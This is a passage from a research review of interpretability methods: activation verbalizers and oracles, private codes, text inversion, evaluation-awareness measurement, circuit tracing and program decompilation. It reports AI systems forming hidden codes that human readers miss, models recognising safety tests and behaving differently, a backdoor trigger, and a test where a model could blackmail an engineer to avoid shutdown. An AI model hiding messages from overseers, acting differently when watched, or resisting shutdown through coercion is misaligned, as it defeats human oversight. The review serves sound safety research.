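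The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as the FVE rose. An audit in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) suggests why. Dingeto changed specific claims in the text from a publicly released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, one at a time, to false alternatives, as one might change "the awards took place in 2002" to "in 1997". If the reconstruction gets no worse, the score doesn't support the original claim. Changing the claim made a noticeable difference for only about 2% of 1,517 claims, even though the reconstructions were good, averaging 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

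Dingeto treats the 2% as a minimum because the method isn't very sensitive. A related check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. But simple probes also recovered specific facts from the activations about a third as accurately as they recovered the general topic. The reconstruction stayed accurate after paraphrasing but got much worse when Dingeto masked the content words. So in this NLA, most of the specific details were probably missing from the activation, and the verbalizer generated them to fit the topic.

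One possible fix is to reward the verbalizer for claims that affect the reconstruction. Dingeto tried two versions of this, and in both the reward rose but the audit results did not improve. The verbalizer had learned to merge and repackage its sentences, which changed what the reward counted.

Oracles' answers also contain invented details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an oracle about a model's response to a request for help bypassing electronic locks. The answer was that users choose the name "C4YOURSELF" to be "sticky" in their minds. That is obviously unrelated to the question, but invented details are harder to spot when they fit it.

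None of these checks covers a claim such as "the model is planning a rhyme". Šekrst and Geld propose assuming that the error rate for uncheckable claims is at least as high as for checkable ones. This is prudent, though nobody has shown that the two rates are related.

### Private codes

The verbalizer and reconstructor might also communicate through features of the wording that a human reader wouldn't notice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such a code by rewriting explanations without changing their meaning. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their points and translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. The FVE fell much further when they removed contradictory claims or cut an explanation to two or three sentences. But these changes also remove information, so the larger drop isn't clear evidence of a code.

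None of the first three tests would catch a code in which "boats" stands for kettles. The French version would contain "bateaux", and the reconstructor could still turn that into the kettle activation. Detecting such a code requires either knowing what the activation contains or using a reconstructor that never learned the code.

Dingeto did both with small networks and artificial texts, which were built from fixed templates for stories and market scenes so that every fact was known. In all five runs of standard training, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed codes, which were false words that the reconstruction depended on. Dingeto then swapped in a reconstructor that had never seen this verbalizer's explanations. For the coded facts, the share of claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, while true claims kept their effect. One code appeared in the part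 of the explanation meant for a fact that the model hadn't yet read.

These networks are far smaller than Claude, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little evidence of codes in their own NLAs. But their tests weren't suited to finding this kind of code. Swapping the reconstructor would be a better test, and it doesn't require knowing the right answers.

### Rewriting the input

An explanation can be true and still reveal nothing about the model's processing. The verbalizer may have recovered the input text from the activation and described that text instead. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* calls this text inversion. The publicly released oracles were trained extensively on this kind of task, since about 600,000 of their roughly one million training examples involve identifying words near the activation.

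Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, asked whether verbalizers reveal anything that someone with only the input couldn't find out. They used a standard benchmark with questions such as which currency a country uses. For comparison, they gave the same language model the input text and the question without the activations.

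| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Verbalizer trained on LatentQA's questions | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Input text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The model without activations did at least as well, so a good score on this benchmark isn't evidence that a verbalizer reads anything beyond the input. Li and colleagues then trained a model to rebuild the input from Llama's activations, and had another model answer from the rebuilt text. This second model got 82% of the currencies right, compared with 79% for the trained verbalizer, but 76% of the athletes' sports, compared with 84%.

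A stricter test changes the information in the problem but keeps the text being examined the same. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, the model received either a complete problem, such as one giving a swimming pool's length and width, or a version giving only the pool's area. The model sometimes wrote the same neutral phrase for both versions, such as "That means we only need to". The oracle received the activations for that phrase and was asked whether the problem was missing information. It gave the same answer for both versions in 53 of 54 cases. When nothing was missing, it still reported missing information 59% of the time.

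The same study also has some evidence that the oracle uses information from the activation. When researchers steered the model slightly towards talking like a pirate, the output hardly changed. A language model that read only the output did not detect the steering, but the oracle did.

The strongest evidence against pure text inversion comes from Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*. Like Blasi Núñez and colleagues, they used copies of four open models that conceal a secret word, here "moon", "ship" or "snow". All three copies of a model received the same prompts, which contained none of the words. At the tokens of the shared text, the NLAs produced the copy's own secret word 12% to 25% of the time and another copy's word at most 2.8% of the time. Since the text was the same for all three copies, the difference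 must have come from the activations.

Torrielli and colleagues also found that explanations mentioned a planted malicious instruction 13 to 66 times more often at tokens inside the instruction than elsewhere. This shows that explanations follow the content, but text inversion would produce the same pattern. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their NLAs sometimes quote the input word for word, though the explanations are too short to copy all of a long input.

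For now, it is safest to assume that an explanation describes the input rather than the activation, unless a comparison like the one with the secret words shows otherwise. Better training hasn't solved this problem. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that four training improvements made oracles more pleasant to use but only marginally more capable.

### Answers from the verbalizer's own knowledge

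A verbalizer may also add things it knows or can work out. To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues invented people with six attributes, including country and favourite food. They trained a subject model on biographies of these people and asked verbalizers that had never seen the biographies to read the attributes from its activations. When both the names and the attributes were fictional, the verbalizers scored zero on all six, although the subject model had learned them.

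In another version, the researchers used realistic names and attributes but shuffled them so that a name no longer suggested a likely country. The verbalizer's answers matched the stereotype better than they matched what the subject model had learned. In a third experiment, only the verbalizer had learned the fictional facts. A verbalizer that faithfully read the activations should have got nothing right, but the trained verbalizer was correct 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Some of the correct answers could be guesses, because each attribute had ten or fewer possible values.

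These results seem to conflict with the NLAs' success at naming the secret words without special training. But every verbalizer has learned the word "moon", whereas the fictional people's attributes were new to the verbalizer. Perhaps a verbalizer can recognise a familiar concept in an unfamiliar model but can't pass on an unfamiliar fact. Li and colleagues also tested earlier methods on models with about 8 billion weights, so their results may not carry over to NLAs.

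An easy check is to run the verbalizer without any activation. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports this check on topics that Qwen3 tends to censor, such as Tiananmen Square. The oracle, itself a copy of Qwen3, sometimes revealed more without the activations than with them. Its training had apparently loosened the censorship, so its answers weren't evidence that it had read hidden knowledge in the subject model. A similar doubt applies to the hidden-motive audit of Claude Haiku 3.5.

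### Information that never reaches the words

Sometimes the explanation leaves out something important in the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. The model may be unable to put the trigger into words even when other methods can detect it in the activations.

In the failures that *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* describes, a simple probe could still find the missing concept inside the fine-tuned oracle, which indicates that the blind spots arose in the oracle. Switching off some of its middle and late layers restored the answers. The failing oracle usually sounded confident, so its tone did not reveal the failure.

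To test for this, a translator can train a probe for the property and compare its results with the explanations. If the probe finds the property and the explanations don't mention it, the problem is in the wording. The test only works for properties somebody has thought to look for, so an explanation that doesn't mention deception is weak evidence that the model isn't being deceptive.

### Measuring evaluation awareness

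Safety tests are less informative if a model recognises them, because it may behave better than it would in ordinary use. A model sometimes writes that it suspects a test, but it might also represent the suspicion without mentioning it. There is no record of the model's true belief to check an explanation against, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether their measurements changed when the belief ought to change.

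The researchers took 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and had a language model grade the explanation for each token. If any of the 50 explanations indicated that Opus thought it was in a test, they counted the whole transcript as showing test awareness. The grader had to distinguish explanations indicating that Opus recognised a test from those that only described the task. For example, "This is a safety evaluation context" counted as recognising a test, but "Indian chemistry exam format" didn't. On 186 explanations that two of the researchers graded by hand, the grader agreed with them 97% of the time.

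On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts counted as aware. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a suspicion in its output. For comparison, 2 of 50 transcripts (4%) from internal coding sessions counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

The researchers also changed the conditions in two ways:

- **Steering.** They added a vector that pushed the model towards or away from representing a test. The measured awareness rose or fell as expected on all six evaluations they tried.
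- **Realism.** They rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like ordinary requests. A chemistry question with four lettered options became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The measured awareness stayed the same or fell on every evaluation, though several of the differences were within the noise.

These results support comparisons, such as the claim that one version of a test seems more artificial to the model than another, but a score of 20% doesn't mean there is a 20% chance that the model believes it is in a test. The score depends heavily on the rule that one explanation out of 50 is enough to count a transcript as aware. If each explanation independently had a 1% chance of mentioning a test, 39% of transcripts would count as aware with 50 tokens (1 − 0.99^50), but only 10% would with 10 tokens.

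The score can also be too low. On a test where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the NLA detected awareness of being tested. The 50 tokens often missed the relevant part of a long response, and even explanations of tokens right next to the written suspicion didn't mention it.

The 5% threshold is also rough. With 2 aware transcripts out of 50, the true rate in coding sessions could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation that scored slightly above 5% might not differ from ordinary use.

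Šekrst and Geld accept that some state in the model tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use, but they object to calling it a belief. The state might represent artificial prompts or the format of a benchmark, and either would respond to more realistic wording as a belief would. The steering experiment doesn't fully answer this objection, because the researchers added their vector at every layer, including the one that the verbalizer reads. The verbalizer may have only described that vector.

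Fraser-Taliente and colleagues claim only that the measure and the belief move in the same direction. Anthropic's announcement presents the explanations as showing what Claude was thinking, so someone who reads only the announcement could easily mistake the measurements for a record of the model's thoughts.

### Making the claims checkable

Three methods from the second half of 2026 are meant to make explanations easier to trust. One changes the subject model, another changes the verbalizer's training, and the third replaces the explanation with example texts.

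Dingeto's method trains the subject model so that simple probes can read chosen facts from its activations. During training, small linear classifiers try to predict those facts from one layer, and their error becomes part of the model's own loss:

total loss = language-modelling loss + w × classifier loss

The number w sets how much the classifiers matter. On the artificial texts, new verbalizers then stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. The model's language-modelling loss rose by only 0.001.

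The results were weaker on Pythia-160M, a small language model with 160 million weights. The chosen facts were whether particular words had appeared recently in the text. When a new verbalizer named such a word, it was right 44% of the time, compared with 6% for an ordinary version of the model. A separate probe was much more reliable. Given one true and one false claim, it scored the true one higher 96% of the time, compared with 82% for the ordinary version.

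Dingeto also simulated an adversary who inserts a lie into an explanation, choosing the lie that harms the reconstruction score least. This removed about 87% of the penalty for lying. The probe still ranked true claims above the lies 95% of the time, while the probe for the ordinary model did no better than guessing.

The protection covers only the facts chosen in advance, and it fades within a few hundred steps of further training unless the classifiers stay in place. Choosing 64 words did no clear harm, but choosing 512 raised the model's loss by 0.14 to 0.20, a large increase. The method shows that the model stores a fact, but not that the model uses it. In Dingeto's experiments, changing the stored facts hardly affected the model's behaviour.

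*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) presents the second method, AVPO. One model tries to rebuild the input text from a single activation, and another answers questions using only the rebuilt text. A reader can then see whether a mistake came from rebuilding the text or from answering the question. Training generates several versions of each text and favours those that preserve the gist, the details, and the exact names and numbers.

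AVPO training raised the average score on questions about the input from 0.389 to 0.624 when a small model read Llama 3.1 8B's activations. The best competing method scored 0.492. In a test on one-sentence medical summaries, the text produced with AVPO included an invented patient name in 10% of cases, compared with 87% to 99% for the other methods.

However, it gave the right name only 3% of the time, so it mostly avoided false names by leaving names out. It also produced few false names before the preference training (6%), which suggests that the improvement came from rebuilding the text instead of answering a direct question about the name. The training also made the output more repetitive. Because AVPO's goal is to recover the input, it is a form of text inversion. It can reduce invented details about the input, but it isn't designed to report what the model concluded.

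De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, train a model to write example texts instead of explanations. It receives a direction v and writes a short text, which the researchers run through the subject model. The reward is the best match between v and the activation h at any token of the text:

score = largest value of cos(v, h)

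The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Anyone with the subject model can check the score by running the text through it, without having to trust the writer.

For example, one passage described letters that stopped arriving after a telegram, and a ration book in the drawer where a man's photograph used to be, but never mentioned war. The text written from its activation began "She didn't speak of the war". The table compares these texts with two alternatives. In the two lower rows, each method had eight attempts to name the concept.

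| Task | Example texts | NLA explanations | Passages from a 10-million-token collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the concept behind a steering vector from ten options | 95.8% | 92.8% | 61.4% |
| Name a concept that a passage suggests but doesn't state | 28.4% | 48.0% | 8.8% |
| Name the unstated middle step of a factual question | 50.0% | 81.5% | 31.5% |

The difference between the first two methods in the top row is within the noise, but the NLA was clearly better at naming the middle step. So although example texts are easier to check, readers don't always learn more from them.

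The texts also fail to activate some features. Sets of eight texts activated 89% of the SAE features tested, and 6.5% of the features stayed off after 64 attempts. Failures were more common for features related to lists and tables (29%) than for features related to topics (0.1%). The texts for a given feature also tended to resemble each other. Feature descriptions based on them matched only 38% of the passages that activated the feature, compared with 71% for descriptions based on passages from the collection.

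An example text that passes the check identifies the direction. A reader still has to work out what the example has in common with other texts that activate that direction, and what the direction does in the model. This method solves the problem of invented evidence but does not address the second part of Šekrst and Geld's distinction.

Šekrst and Geld recommend reporting the two kinds of claim separately and testing the second kind by editing it, as in the rhyme experiment. For example, if the explanation is "household scene; the model is looking for somewhere to heat water", a translator could change the second clause to "somewhere to store crockery" and run both versions through the reconstructor. If the two reconstructions are the same, the score did not support the clause, and the translator should mark it as unverified. If they differ, the translator can add the difference to the model's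 activation and see whether "stove" becomes less likely and "shelf" more likely.

Checking a claim such as "the model suspects a test" is harder, because someone first has to specify what the model would do differently if the claim were true.

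## Joining descriptions into relationships

A translator who has tested descriptions of everything active at the last "the" of the kettle prompt still has to find out how those parts interact. The "kitchen equipment" feature might raise the score of "stove" directly, only through another feature, or not at all.

A translator can look for the missing relationships by writing rules or a program that makes the same predictions as the network, or by tracing how the network's parts influence each other on a particular text.

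### Rules that match the predictions

Researchers have extracted rules from neural networks since at least 1991, at first from very small ones. For networks that read a sequence one item at a time, the usual goal was a finite automaton, a short list of states with rules for moving between them. For example, a network might read 0s and 1s and report whether the number of 1s is even. If its activations fall into two clusters, "even so far" and "odd so far", and each 1 moves the network from one cluster to the other, then those two states and the rule for switching explain how it gets its answer.

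A language model is unlikely to reduce to a few states, but rules may describe part of its behaviour. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, tested rules based on up to seven preceding tokens. For each token, a rule either keeps it, ignores it or allows any token in its place. For the kettle prompt, one rule might match "put", then any word, then "on the". If the training text contains 40 such passages and "stove" comes next in 12 of them, the rule gives "stove" a probability of 12/40 = 0.30.

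For every prediction, Nguyen picked whichever of the 378 distinct rules of this kind had probabilities closest to the model's. For a model with 160 million weights trained on simple children's stories, the rule and the model agreed on the most likely token up to 79% of the time. For a larger model trained on Wikipedia, the figure was 68%. In one story, both the model and the closest rule continued "Roxy loved to" with "play", although the actual next word was "climb".

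These figures are inflated because Nguyen chose each rule after seeing the model's output. A procedure that always uses the longest run of recent tokens that also occurs in the training text agreed with the story model only 57% of the time. Nguyen calls the rules descriptions rather than explanations because nothing determines in advance which of them will apply. A usable translation would also need the counts from the training text and a procedure for choosing which rule to apply.

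Predictions that hardly changed across five training runs tended to have a close match among the rules, even in contexts that were rare in the training text. Early in training, the model's predictions resembled the shorter rules, and later they shifted from these towards the longer ones.

### Programs recovered from small networks

A program can describe both a network's answers and how the network computes them. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) recover such programs automatically in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*. RASP is a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. They select some earlier positions, gather information from them, and transform the result at each position.

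The method begins by rewriting the whole network as a program, with a separate variable for every path through the layers. The rewriting is exact if a simpler linear step can replace the network's rescaling steps. The method then removes whatever has little effect on the output and tries to replace the remaining tables of numbers with simple named operations. One four-layer network, trained to find the most frequent character in a string, became a program of 16,201,616 lines. After pruning, three were left:

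1. Work out how often each character has appeared.
2. Use these frequencies as scores.
3. Turn the scores into a prediction.

A one-layer network trained on the same task started at 56 lines and ended with an equivalent program.

Another network copied strings in which no token appears twice. In its program, each position stores the token just before it. The program finds the position whose stored token matches the current one and outputs that position's own token. If the string is "c a b" and the network has just written "c", the match is the position of "a", which stores "c", so the next output is "a". The same program works for strings of any length, whereas a wiring diagram for a three-token string would need redrawing for four tokens.

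Huang and colleagues trained their networks on strings of fewer than 50 tokens and tested them on strings of up to 150. They counted a program as successful if, on at least 90% of inputs, it gave the same answers as the network at every position that mattered.

| Task | Networks that coped with longer strings | Networks that didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms such as sorting and copying | 8 of 8 decompiled | 0 of 3 decompiled |
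| Artificial languages | 9 of 14 decompiled | 0 of 3 decompiled |

So the networks that had learned a general procedure were usually readable, and the others weren't. This fits Lillicrap and Kording's contrast between tic-tac-toe and Go. But a failed decompilation doesn't prove that no short program exists. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss one, for example when the rescaling steps are hard to simplify.

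They think an entire language model is unlikely to be a simple program, because its training data is so varied, but it might contain short programs for particular tasks. The copying routine is a promising sign, since researchers had already found the same mechanism, called an induction head, in real language models.

### A case where the right answer is known

Nobody knows exactly what a network should learn from ordinary text. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) generated the text themselves so that they could work this out. They used hidden Markov models. Such a model moves at random between hidden states and outputs tokens with probabilities that depend on its state. Someone who sees only the tokens can't be sure of the state, so the best they can do is keep a probability for each state and update it after every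 token. Shai and colleagues call this set of probabilities a belief state.

Here is an invented example with two states. A story moves between a kitchen and a garden, but the reader sees only the words "cup" and "leaf". In the kitchen, the next word is "cup" 80% of the time. In the garden, it is "leaf" 80% of the time. After each word there is a 10% chance that the story moves to the other place. Let b be the probability that the story is in the kitchen. When the reader sees "cup", b changes in two steps:

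p = 0.8b ÷ (0.8b + 0.2(1 − b))

b(new) = 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p)

The first step accounts for the evidence from the word, and the second accounts for a possible move. If b starts at 0.5, p is 0.8 and the new b is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. For "leaf", the 0.8 and the 0.2 in the first line swap places.

| Words so far | Probability of kitchen | Probability that "cup" comes next |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.50 |
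| cup | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| cup, cup | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| cup, cup, leaf | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| leaf, cup, cup | 0.77 | 0.66 |

The last two rows have the same words in a different order, so counting cups isn't enough. Every possible belief is a point on a line between 0 and 1 when there are two states, or a point in a triangle when there are three, with certainty about one state at each corner.

Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on a three-state process whose belief states form a fractal in the triangle. They used linear regression to predict the three probabilities from the 64 numbers in the residual stream, and the predictions reproduced the fractal. When they shuffled which probabilities belonged to which text, the predicted points clustered at the centre of the triangle, so the regression couldn't have produced the pattern on its own. For this network, "the process is 74% likely to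 be in the first state" would be a checkable statement about an activation.

The activations can also contain more than the next-token distribution requires. Another process outputs two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, but the first still matters for the third. The network represented such cases differently. Distances between activations closely followed distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) and followed differences in the next-token distribution much less closely (R² = 0.31). The researchers had to combine activations from several layers to see this, because the information had partly disappeared by the last layer. Regression shows that the information is present but doesn't by itself establish that the network uses it.

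*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) notes that researchers have also found these maps in recurrent networks, and interprets attention as moving information within the map.

Real text depends on many hidden factors. If the story also switches between past and present tense, there are four combinations of place and tense. A single map of all four needs three dimensions, but separate lines for place and tense need only two in total. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained networks on text with five hidden factors. A joint map of these factors would need 3^5 − 1 = 242 dimensions, while separate maps would need 5 × 2 = 10. About 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations. Even when added noise made separate maps less accurate, the networks began with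 roughly ten dimensions and only later used more. A translator could therefore write five short accounts instead of one that covers 243 combinations.

All of these texts were strings of artificial tokens. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, hid a known process in text closer to English. A language model wrote ordinary documents while software steered it along one of eight unrelated SAE features. The eight formed a ring, and the steering occasionally moved to a neighbouring feature. Jerpelea then trained a new, small transformer on these documents. A regression on its activations identified the current feature 58% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing and 76% for an ideal observer with full knowledge of the process.

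A comparison network did nearly as well (52%), even though its training text moved between the eight features in no particular order. So most of the success came from recognising the features rather than their order around the ring. But when Jerpelea averaged the activations for each feature and checked all 2,520 ways of arranging eight items in a circle, the true order fitted best in the network trained on the ring and did not stand out in the comparison network.

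Nobody knows the hidden states of a real language model, so researchers have to search for maps without known states to check them against. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked in Gemma-2-9B for groups of SAE features whose combined activity forms a triangle or a tetrahedron. Such a shape can arise by accident if each feature just covers its own corner, so Levinson tested whether a point's position in the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did. Five of the 13 candidate groups passed at least one version of this test. Levinson reports in one place that none of the random comparison groups passed and in another that one did.

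Only one of the five also had support from steering. Its corners seem to be third-person, first-person and second-person text, though a judge couldn't reliably recognise the second-person corner. Its steering score was 0.42, compared with 0.36 for a random group. Levinson reasonably calls the evidence preliminary.

### Building an attribution graph

Tracing circuits doesn't require anyone to know the process behind the text. The best-known method is the attribution graph, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed at Anthropic. It works as follows:

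1. **Replace the MLPs.** Researchers train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that reads the residual stream and predicts what the MLPs will output. Each of its features reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones.
2. **Fix the rest for one prompt.** The researchers run the original model on the prompt and hold its attention patterns constant. They also add error nodes, which supply whatever the features failed to reproduce, so that the final numbers match the original exactly.
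3. **Calculate the links.** The influence of one feature on another is the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight of the connection between them.
4. **Prune.** Software removes the nodes and links that contribute little to the output.
5. **Label and group.** People read the remaining features and combine those with similar roles.
6. **Test.** The researchers suppress or swap features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

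Because attention is fixed, the links into a feature simply add up. Suppose the feature "say Austin" receives these inputs, with invented numbers:

| Source | Activation | Weight | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| "say a capital" | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| "Dallas" | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| error nodes | | | 0.4 |
| Total | | | 4.6 |

A translator could then write that about half of the input to "say Austin" came from "Texas", a third came from "say a capital", and 9% is unexplained.

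### From Dallas to Austin

The names in that table come from the Dallas experiment that Šekrst and Geld cite. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues ran it in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) to find out whether Claude 3.5 Haiku had memorised the capital of the state containing Dallas or worked out the state first. In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and the word "capital" activates "say a capital" features. Both sets of features then promote "Austin", partly through "say Austin" features.

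To test this, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed one group at a time. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model continue with something other than a capital. These results, together with the swap to California described earlier, are good evidence that the model uses an intermediate step. The researchers had also fixed their labels and groups before measuring any effects, so they couldn't adjust their explanation to fit the results.

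The graph also links "Dallas" directly to "Austin", so an accurate account has to include both the two-step route and the shortcut the model uses alongside it.

Such a graph covers only one prompt. Relationships that hold across prompts are harder to find, because the raw weights link many features that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues avoided this problem for addition by keeping only features that were active on at least ten of 10,000 sums. Most of the remaining links made sense. For 36 + 59, some features respond when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and promote answers ending in 5, while others estimate the size of the answer. Almost no feature represents the full answer until the last few layers.

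### What the graph leaves out

The features reproduce the original model only roughly. Without corrections from error nodes, the best replacement for a small 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The researchers excluded prompts where the model was very confident, so the share on ordinary text would probably be higher. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average reconstruction error was 21.7%, even with 30 million features.

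Pruning then removes more. Ameisen and colleagues use a completeness score, which is roughly the share of the important inputs in the graph that come from features still in it. For one prompt about an acronym, it fell like this:

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

At fifteen words per node, a description of the 55-node version would take about 825 words. It would be easy to read, but it would omit nearly a third of the important inputs. Even after pruning, many graphs have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links.

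A more serious gap is that the method follows the information that attention moves from one token to another, but doesn't explain why it moves. In another example, the model had to complete "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has clear paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to the three letters, but "National" has hardly any influence. The researchers suspect that it mainly affects where attention goes, which the graph can't show.

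A graph may also be simpler than the model it describes. In the original model, "Copenhagen" features in one layer may strengthen similar features in the next, and so on for several layers. A cross-layer feature represents all of this as one step, which shortens the average path in one example from 3.7 links to 2.3. But in that example, features for Copenhagen and Denmark seemed to reinforce one another repeatedly, and the shorter graph leaves this out. If the model does work this way, the shorter graph is easier to read but wrong about the mechanism.

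The researchers tested the links by switching features off in the real model. The influence shown in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect on other features. Predictions about a change were reasonably accurate one layer later, but the errors grew quickly over further layers. An individual link is therefore a hypothesis worth testing, and a long chain of untested links deserves much less trust.

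Lindsey and colleagues report that, by their own judgement, the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the published examples from these successes, and they say even those examples capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. When the method works, an experienced researcher can usually understand the overall picture in an hour or two, although testing it takes longer.

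Other groups can now check these claims. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for tracing circuits in popular open models, and Neuronpedia has published replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI. Some details may change. In Anthropic's comparison, neurons gave worse graphs than transcoder features, but Arora and colleagues have since found neuron circuits as sparse as those built from SAE features.

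### Sparser networks and automatic descriptions

Another approach is to train a network with fewer connections to trace. In November 2025, OpenAI reported on small transformers trained with nearly all their weights held at zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. One model had to close a piece of text in Python code with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. Its circuit was small enough to describe in a sentence: one neuron detects a quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the text.

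Holding weights at zero makes a model less capable for its size, and OpenAI struggled to keep larger sparse models readable. A description of a sparse model also applies only to that model. OpenAI has tried to connect sparse models to existing ordinary ones, but the results were preliminary.

For ordinary models, the slowest step is grouping and labelling the features, which people still mostly do by hand, though researchers have started to automate it. One proposal is to test a graph's features on variations of the prompt and group those that respond alike. With the Dallas prompt, features that respond similarly to "Oakland" and "Miami" might belong together. Another proposal is to split a circuit into separate chains, each responsible for one skill.

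The decompiler is the most complete automatic method so far. Its variables are built from tokens and positions, so they already have names, which would be hard to reproduce in a large model. A feature in a language model needs a label, and any mistake in that label makes the description of the whole circuit wrong too.

### Whether the search is feasible

*Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* proves that basic circuit-finding queries are infeasible to answer for some networks, even approximately. A typical query is to find the smallest set of units that can reproduce a network's output without the rest. Trying every set is impractical even for a network with only 100 units, which has 2^100, or about 10^30, possible sets. Testing them all at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years. A hardness proof also rules out any other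 method that would be fast on every network. Such proofs usually assume that P ≠ NP, the unproved but widely held view that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find.

These are worst-case results. Making a school timetable is also hard in the worst case, but schools manage it every year because real timetables aren't designed to be difficult and schools don't need the best possible one. Training produces only a tiny fraction of all possible networks, and circuits in that fraction may be easier to find. Cutting 16 million lines to three is evidence that they sometimes are. No theorem guarantees this, though, and a large language model could be closer to the hard cases than a network that counts characters.

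The proofs limit what a translator can claim. Pruning finds a circuit that works, but showing that it is the smallest takes further evidence. Testing the circuit on samples doesn't establish that it works on every input, so the compact proofs by Gross and colleagues are valuable where they are possible.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

A network can have more than one circuit that accounts for the same output. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the route through "Texas" adds 3 to the score of "Austin", the shortcut from "Dallas" adds 1, and the next-best answer scores 0.5. Either route alone would keep "Austin" in first place. A search for the smallest sufficient circuit could return the shortcut, even though it contributed only a quarter of the score.

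The problem in this case comes from asking whether "Austin" still scores highest. If the translator instead asks how much each route adds to the score, the answer includes both routes with the right sizes. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel routes on almost every prompt they examined, and Shone and Dunlap likewise had to change many neurons to make a model get a single fact wrong. Looking for a single circuit behind an answer is therefore usually a mistake.

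Huang and colleagues say that training from different random starts, or pruning with different settings, can produce different programs, though the programs are often similar in practice. They recovered two programs for copying strings in which no pair of neighbouring tokens repeats. One records groups of three tokens in a single variable, and the other does everything by selecting and gathering. Both describe the same behaviour, so we couldn't choose between them by testing the output alone.

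Two programs that come from separately trained networks may each be right about their own network. To choose between programs that come from the same network, the translator needs an intervention for which they predict different results. One program might predict that changing a stored token will alter the output, while the other predicts no effect. If nobody can find such an intervention, publishing both programs is more honest than choosing the shorter one.

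### Whether a part has a meaning of its own

A last objection to the labels on the nodes comes from holism, the view that a word has its meaning only through its relations to many other words. If the same is true of the parts of a network, no description of a single part can be complete.

*Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod, 2026) defends a holist account of how language models represent word meanings. SAE features seem to count against this account because they suggest that "king" might just be a sum of "masculine", "royal" and "leader". Grindrod replies that a word's representation can be rebuilt from pieces without those pieces being parts of the word's meaning. For example, if you printed each English word on its own sheet of paper and cut every sheet into ten strips, many strips would be interchangeable between words, but none would mean anything.

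Real features also work poorly as basic meanings. When Grindrod looked up the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*, the most active feature by far was for forms of "grow". Weaker ones covered endings in "-ing", words that lead to "me" or "myself", and verbs about the body. The main feature nearly repeats the word instead of breaking down its meaning. Grindrod concludes that features are more items in the web of related meanings, on the same level as words.

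This argument is about meaning, and it mostly doesn't affect circuit tracing, because researchers can suppress "Texas" and watch "say Austin" weaken without a theory of what "Texas" means. But a label that is accurate enough for one circuit may still mislead someone reading another. Lindsey and colleagues found that one of their "Texas" features responds to text about law and government in the state. That made no difference to the Dallas question, but it could matter a great deal in a prompt about a court case.

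The text can include the relations between features. According to Grindrod, two models capture a word's meaning in the same way to the extent that the word has the same nearest neighbours in both, even if none of the models' dimensions match. A translator could treat features similarly by writing entries with cross-references. The entry for the kettle feature would list its label, its closest neighbours, the features that activate it, the features it activates, and the prompts on which somebody has tested those links.

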